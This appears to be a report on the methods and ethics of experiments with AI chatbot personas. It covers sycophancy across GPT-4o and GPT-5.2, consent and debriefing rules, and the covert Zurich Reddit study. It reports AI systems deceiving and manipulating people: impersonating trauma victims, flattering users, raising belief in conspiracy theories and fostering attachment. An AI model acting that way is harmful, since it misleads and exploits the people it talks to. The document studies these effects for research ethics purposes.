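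The two studies suggest that leaving out memory doesn't greatly distort the average results of experiments lasting up to a month. They provide less evidence about products that can draw on years of conversations or a person's email and calendar. Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that memory and sycophancy reinforce each other, because a chatbot that knows a user's opinions can agree with them before the user states them. An experiment could test this by assigning users to either a flattering or a plain chatbot and turning on memory for half of each group.

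### The same prompt in an older and a newer model

Many of the personas described so far ran on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, while products in late 2026 run newer models. Conlon and Schwardmann could check whether a persona's effect carries over from one generation to the next, because they randomly assigned each conversation to GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2 as well as to one of the two prompts.

The first two rows of the table show how much each adviser changed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings, compared with no chat. Changes are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the choices moved closer together.

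| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adviser | −0.171 | −0.261 |
| More sycophantic adviser | −0.118 | +0.054 |
| Effect of the added sentence | +0.053 | +0.315 |

The same sentence had about six times as much effect in the newer model, GPT-5.2, as in GPT-4o. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, the effect was still about three times as large (0.270 versus 0.084). The average across both models, about 0.18, describes neither well. A team that had used only GPT-4o might have concluded that extra sycophancy hardly matters, while a team that had used only GPT-5.2 might have concluded that it cancels everything people gain from the advice.

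The published tests compare GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o separately under each prompt, and the difference is clear for the more sycophantic adviser (p = 0.001) but not for the ordinary one (p = 0.07). GPT-5.2 may follow the instruction more closely, or it may argue more convincingly for whichever side it takes. The choice of model also affected people's opinions of the conversation more than the persona did. On a five-point scale, people rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o, while the added sentence lowered usefulness ratings by 0.07 points.

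Results can change even when a product's name stays the same, as they did between the two versions of GPT-4o in the political persuasion experiments.

Rerunning an old prompt in a new model can therefore be hard to interpret. Suppose the invented team does this and the effect of flattery rises from 3 points to 5, but the new chatbot also gives 2.4 compliments per reply instead of 1.6. The new model may influence people more easily, or it may just flatter them more. To find out, the team could add a third chatbot that runs the new model with a toned-down prompt, so that the chatbot gives 1.6 compliments per reply again. If the effect returned to 3 points, the amount of flattery would explain the change, but if it stayed at 5, something else about the new model would be responsible.

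### What to record for a later comparison

That test is possible only if the team kept enough from the original study to measure the old dose. GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for reporting research that uses language models, is a good place to start. Besides the prompts, model version, dates and settings that any such study should archive, a later comparison with products needs these records:

- **Anything the software added:** summaries, reminders and other text that the model received besides its prompt and the participant's messages.
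- **What was switched on:** memory, search, voice, safety filters, and limits on the length or speed of replies.
- **The conversations:** full transcripts where consent allows, or otherwise at least the chatbot's side with personal details removed.
- **A standard set of messages:** the messages themselves and each chatbot's replies to them.
- **The scoring:** the rubric, the judge's version and instructions, and the score of every reply.

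The standard messages are easy to keep and especially useful. In two years, someone could send them to the products then on sale and check whether the old persona falls within their range, without recruiting any participants. The original judge may no longer be available by then, but because the team kept its chatbots' replies, a new judge can score the old and new replies together, so a change of judge won't be mistaken for a change in the products.

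## What do ethics review, consent and debriefing require?

An ethics committee would find it awkward that the invented team has to flatter half its participants to learn whether flattery distorts people's judgement of a real quarrel. Other teams set out to mislead people or make them grow attached to a chatbot. If the consent form explains the manipulation in advance, participants will be on their guard, and the experiment will measure how people respond to a manipulation they were warned about.

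### What the team may hold back

UMaine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* distinguishes deception, which is telling participants something false, from incomplete disclosure, which is leaving something out. The invented team can use incomplete disclosure without deception. It can tell participants "You will discuss a quarrel with an AI chatbot", which is true for both groups. Adding that the chatbot gives impartial advice would be deception.

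The main US rules are federal regulations, set out in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). They apply to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so they may not cover a company that tests personas on its own users with its own money. Where they apply, an institutional review board (IRB) usually has to approve the study. A persona experiment could take one of four routes.

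| Route | Main conditions | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" | Adults agree in advance, including to any deception; the intervention is brief and harmless; privacy is protected | Ten minutes with a flattering chatbot |
| Full consent | The risks are as low as sound design allows, and reasonable given what the study may teach | A strong persona that participants know about |
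| Consent with details withheld | Minimal risk, and the study would be impracticable otherwise | Several days with a warm chatbot |
| No consent | The same as for withholding details | Undisclosed AI accounts, if they could ever meet the conditions |

"Minimal risk" means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine tests. CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations* lists, in an older wording, two more conditions for withholding details or skipping consent. Doing so must not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare, and researchers must explain afterwards whenever appropriate.

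A federal advisory committee interpreted the exemption in recommendations published by HHS (2017). It took "brief" to mean between a few minutes and a few hours, all on one day. Kirk and colleagues' British study, which involved four weeks of conversations, would not have qualified had it needed US approval. The committee also considered a simulated dating app on which every student is rejected by a date who is really a researcher. The students agree in advance that they won't be told everything about the study, but it still doesn't qualify, because many would feel humiliated by the rejection and perhaps again by the debriefing. In a study of flattery, the debriefing may embarrass participants even though the conversation is pleasant.

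UMaine doesn't require participants to agree in advance to incomplete disclosure for a study to be exempt. However, the advisory committee describes a study as deceptive when diners know they will fill in a survey but not what it is about. Asking participants for this agreement takes one sentence, so the invented team should ask.

UMaine also forbids deceiving people about anything significant enough to affect their willingness to take part. This rule is hard for attachment studies to meet, since some people would refuse if they knew the chatbot was built to make them fond of it. A consent form can describe the risk without revealing the experimental conditions: "Some people come to feel close to the chatbot and may miss it when the study ends."

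Universities have begun to add rules for AI. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI) in Human Subjects*, updated in May 2025, requires researchers to tell participants when and how they will interact with generative AI, or else follow the rules on deception. Researchers must also disclose what they don't know about how the AI may behave. UCCS's *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026) requires a plain explanation of the tool's role and its privacy risks. A team can meet these requirements without revealing the persona.

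A general warning doesn't have to invalidate the measurement either. Costello and colleagues told participants at the start that information in the study might be inaccurate, and the AI still raised belief in conspiracy theories. The warning may have reduced the effect, but everyone received it, so the comparison between groups was still fair.

### An experiment on people who had not agreed

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich did without consent. They used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The researchers described the experiment in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*

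Each post was assigned at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalized:** they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community aligned:** a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, wrote the reply.

In every condition, the software produced 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. The generic replies earned deltas 17% of the time, the personalized ones 18% and the fine-tuned model's 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The comparison with humans is weak because nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts, which were later deleted.

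Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This was a scientific problem as well as an ethical one, because a reader who awards a delta to a supposed survivor may be responding to the experience and not the argument. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for guessing users' personal details falsely stated that they had given informed consent.

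Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports the researchers' defence. They apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and that people come to this forum asking for arguments against their views. They add in their draft that paid participants who know they are being watched may not behave as people do in real life, which is a weakness of most persona experiments.

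The forum's moderators objected that nobody had asked them and that the accounts had impersonated people. They said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but would not accept the manipulation of members. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Testing on a copy is much safer, though it can't show whether the author of a post would have changed their mind.

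The researchers' argument shows why secrecy was useful, but not that consent was impracticable. They could have recruited forum members who agreed that an AI might reply to their posts in the next few months. Those members would have been a little more suspicious, but they wouldn't have known which replies to suspect. The moderators might have refused to allow even this, but expecting a refusal is not a good reason not to ask. None of the three conditions required invented identities, either.

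### Advice in Zurich, authority in the United States

According to a university spokesperson quoted by 404 Media, the faculty's ethics committee warned in advance that the study was "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. According to the draft, the committee approved the study. The university said the committee's assessments were recommendations and "not legally binding", and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project.

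A US board has more power over the research it covers than the Zurich committee had. It can demand changes, reject a study, or suspend one that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has rejected. With these powers, the Zurich committee could have made its three pieces of advice conditions of going ahead. That committee belongs to one faculty, and other research in Switzerland may face different rules.

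The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, according to the moderators. At first it declined to stop publication, saying the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send formal legal demands. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

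### Correcting false claims

A debriefing can sometimes reverse an experiment's effects. Costello and colleagues debriefed every participant whose AI had argued for a conspiracy theory. Participants first read that the AI might have used fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation, including the first AI's instructions, and rebutted each false claim.

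In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points during this debriefing and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, reached 99% after the first conversation and finished at 10%.

These reversals are large, but they don't show that the debriefing undid every effect of the experiment. People gave the final rating just after learning that they had probably been misled, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Participants whose AI had argued against their theory from the start ended 12.1 points below their starting level, and those who were misled and then corrected finished about 6 points more inclined to believe than that group. The first conversation had also raised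 trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale and increased belief in other conspiracy theories. The researchers didn't measure either again after the debriefing.

A correction that works on average can still fail for some participants. Before participants leave, a team could check each person's final rating and offer a further conversation, with a person if possible, to anyone still well above their starting point. When an AI has misled people with true facts, the debriefing also has to supply the context that the AI left out.

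### When there is nothing to fact-check

A second chatbot can't fact-check praise such as "You're an excellent judge of people." The invented team can tell participants that its chatbot was instructed to praise everyone, but this may not make them less sure of themselves. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues found that warning banners during a chat didn't reliably reduce people's confidence in themselves, and an explanation afterwards may work no better.

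The team also cannot simply undo the flattery by having a chatbot argue the friend's side. That would intervene in a real relationship a second time, and nobody in the study knows who was at fault. In a more modest debriefing, the team would give participants their transcript with the compliments marked, list what the chatbot failed to ask about the friend, and suggest waiting a few days before acting on the conversation. The team could randomly assign half the flattered group to this version and half to a short written explanation, then ask for a third rating. If both halves remained about 3 points surer than the plain-chatbot group, neither debriefing would have worked.

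Attachment is even harder to address in a debriefing, because people can understand how a chatbot works and still miss it. Most participants in the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues didn't believe that AI is truly conscious, yet many stayed to say goodbye to their chatbot. The researchers ended the study with what they call an extensive off-boarding procedure, which explained the research and provided resources on relationships between people and AI. They took their measurements before this procedure, so the results can't show whether it reduced attachment. A follow-up a month later would have helped to show this.

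### Safeguards during a long study

Kirk and colleagues had approval from the UK AI Security Institute and an ethics committee at Oxford. During every conversation, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants also received a weekly debriefing with educational material related to their topics.

Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. These results suggest that distress was uncommon, but they provide little evidence about attachment, because someone who is growing too fond of a chatbot probably feels fine and has no reason to press a button.

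The study's researchers looked for people who, over the course of the study, liked the AI less but felt sadder when each week's conversations ended, which they consider a sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who received a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. About 800 people received a relationship-seeking version, so the personas may have produced some 35 extra cases (800/23). These cases are not diagnoses, because the classification used only the direction of each trend, however slight. The approaching end of the study may also explain some of the sadness.

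Because participants answer weekly, a team could watch for this pattern during the study, contact anyone whose sadness rises sharply and offer them an early exit. Payment shouldn't discourage them from leaving. Kirk and colleagues paid bonuses for completed weeks, and Akbulut and colleagues paid $4 for completing all five sessions. Bonuses reduce dropout, but a team could also pay them to people who leave because the study upsets them.

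Pilots can catch problems earlier. Akbulut and colleagues had 119 people try their chatbots for two days, read the conversations, and found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content. They report changing the instructions in every condition, which also avoids the confound that a safeguard in only one condition would create. At the end they debriefed everyone, including people who had dropped out, told them which condition they had been in, and offered to delete their data.

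### Whom to exclude and when to stop

US review boards must check for additional safeguards when participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. NC State University also asks researchers to consider whether participants can understand that a generative AI makes mistakes and isn't sentient. The people most at risk in an attachment study might be severely lonely, recently bereaved or already dependent on a companion chatbot.

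The team should screen people before assigning them to a persona, so that the groups stay comparable. It also has to decide before screening how to respond to the answers, because someone who reports suicidal thoughts needs more than a message saying that they don't qualify.

Screening out vulnerable people protects them, but it also means researchers learn less about how AI affects them. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population and warn that vulnerable users may face more serious harm, which average results can't reveal. One compromise is to start with low-risk participants and admit higher-risk people only if the first results are reassuring, giving them shorter exposure and involving a clinician.

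The team also needs rules for stopping. It might end a conversation and bring in a trained person at any mention of self-harm. It also needs a threshold for pausing the whole study. Suppose 2% of people normally report distress after discussing a quarrel, and the team decides to pause if six or more of the first 100 flattered participants do so. If flattery made no difference, the study would still pause by chance about 1.5% of the time. If flattery raised the rate to 10%, the study would pause 94% of the time, but if it raised the rate to 5%, the study would pause only 38% of the time. A small pilot can therefore detect a serious problem but miss a moderate one. Someone outside the team should check the reports, so that the people running the study don't see the results by condition as they come in.

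### Where the transcripts go

A participant describing a quarrel may reveal details about her health and marriage, and her friend's name. If the chatbot runs on a company's model, every message goes to that company, and scoring the transcripts with an LLM judge may send them to another. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues reached models from four developers through an intermediary, OpenRouter, used OpenAI's models to classify the conversations, and had a Perplexity model check the claims. They also put the conversations from their first experiment online for anyone to browse. Publishing conversations lets other researchers check the work, but participants need to know about it before they start typing.

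Running an open model avoids some of this, but a team should check which model each step uses. Kirk and colleagues' chatbot was an open Llama model, yet they used GPT-4o to summarize past conversations for the versions with memory.

NC State University requires participants' explicit advance consent and a security review before researchers give identifiable data to an AI tool. UCCS requires researchers to say whether the data will train future models. The invented team should ask people not to use real names, and software on the team's own server should replace any that still appear before sending a message to the company.

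The friend in the story has not consented to anything. The federal definition of a human subject includes any living person about whom researchers obtain identifiable private information, so a friend who can be identified may count as one. Removing names helps, but a distinctive story can still identify someone.

If people can withdraw their data after the debriefing, the team has to keep a link between each person and their transcript, which makes the data less anonymous. Withdrawals can also bias the result. Suppose 25 of the 500 flattered participants had become 20 points surer of themselves, and they withdraw out of embarrassment. The group's average rise then drops from 5 points to 4.2, and the measured effect of flattery drops from 3 points to 2.2. The team should honour the requests and report how many came from each group.

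### Would a weaker persona be safer?

Committees may ask for a milder persona, which is often sensible. But a milder persona usually has a smaller effect, which takes more participants to detect. If halving the flattery halved its effect to 1.5 points, the team would need 4,000 participants instead of 1,000 to measure it with the same relative precision. It would then flatter 2,000 people at half strength instead of 500 at full strength. If harm is proportional to the strength of the flattery, the total harm doubles, although each person bears half as much. If mild flattery does no harm, the larger study is safer.

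A weaker persona isn't always less risky. In Kirk and colleagues' study, attachment was greater at a dose of 0.5 than at 1, so an ethics committee that required halving the strongest dose would have increased attachment. The safest way to find the dose at which attachment peaks is to raise the dose in steps, testing each step on a small group and checking the participants' welfare.

Researchers can also keep a persona within the range of released products and argue that people already meet such chatbots in daily life. This supports the case for minimal risk but doesn't prove it. Few of Kirk and colleagues' participants had been using AI for companionship every day, so a month of warm conversations every weekday was not ordinary for most of them. A common product can also be harmful, and that possibility may be the reason for running a study.

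The invented team could compare the default model with a version that flatters less, so that nobody receives more flattery than the product already gives. This would show how the existing amount of flattery affects people, but not how a more flattering product would. If a company might plausibly release such a product, there is a case for testing it first on a few hundred consenting adults who will be debriefed.

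The team also has to consider how others might use its results. US ethics boards are told not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a risk of the research. A study that identifies the most habit-forming level of warmth could therefore pass review even if its main readers were companies looking for that level.
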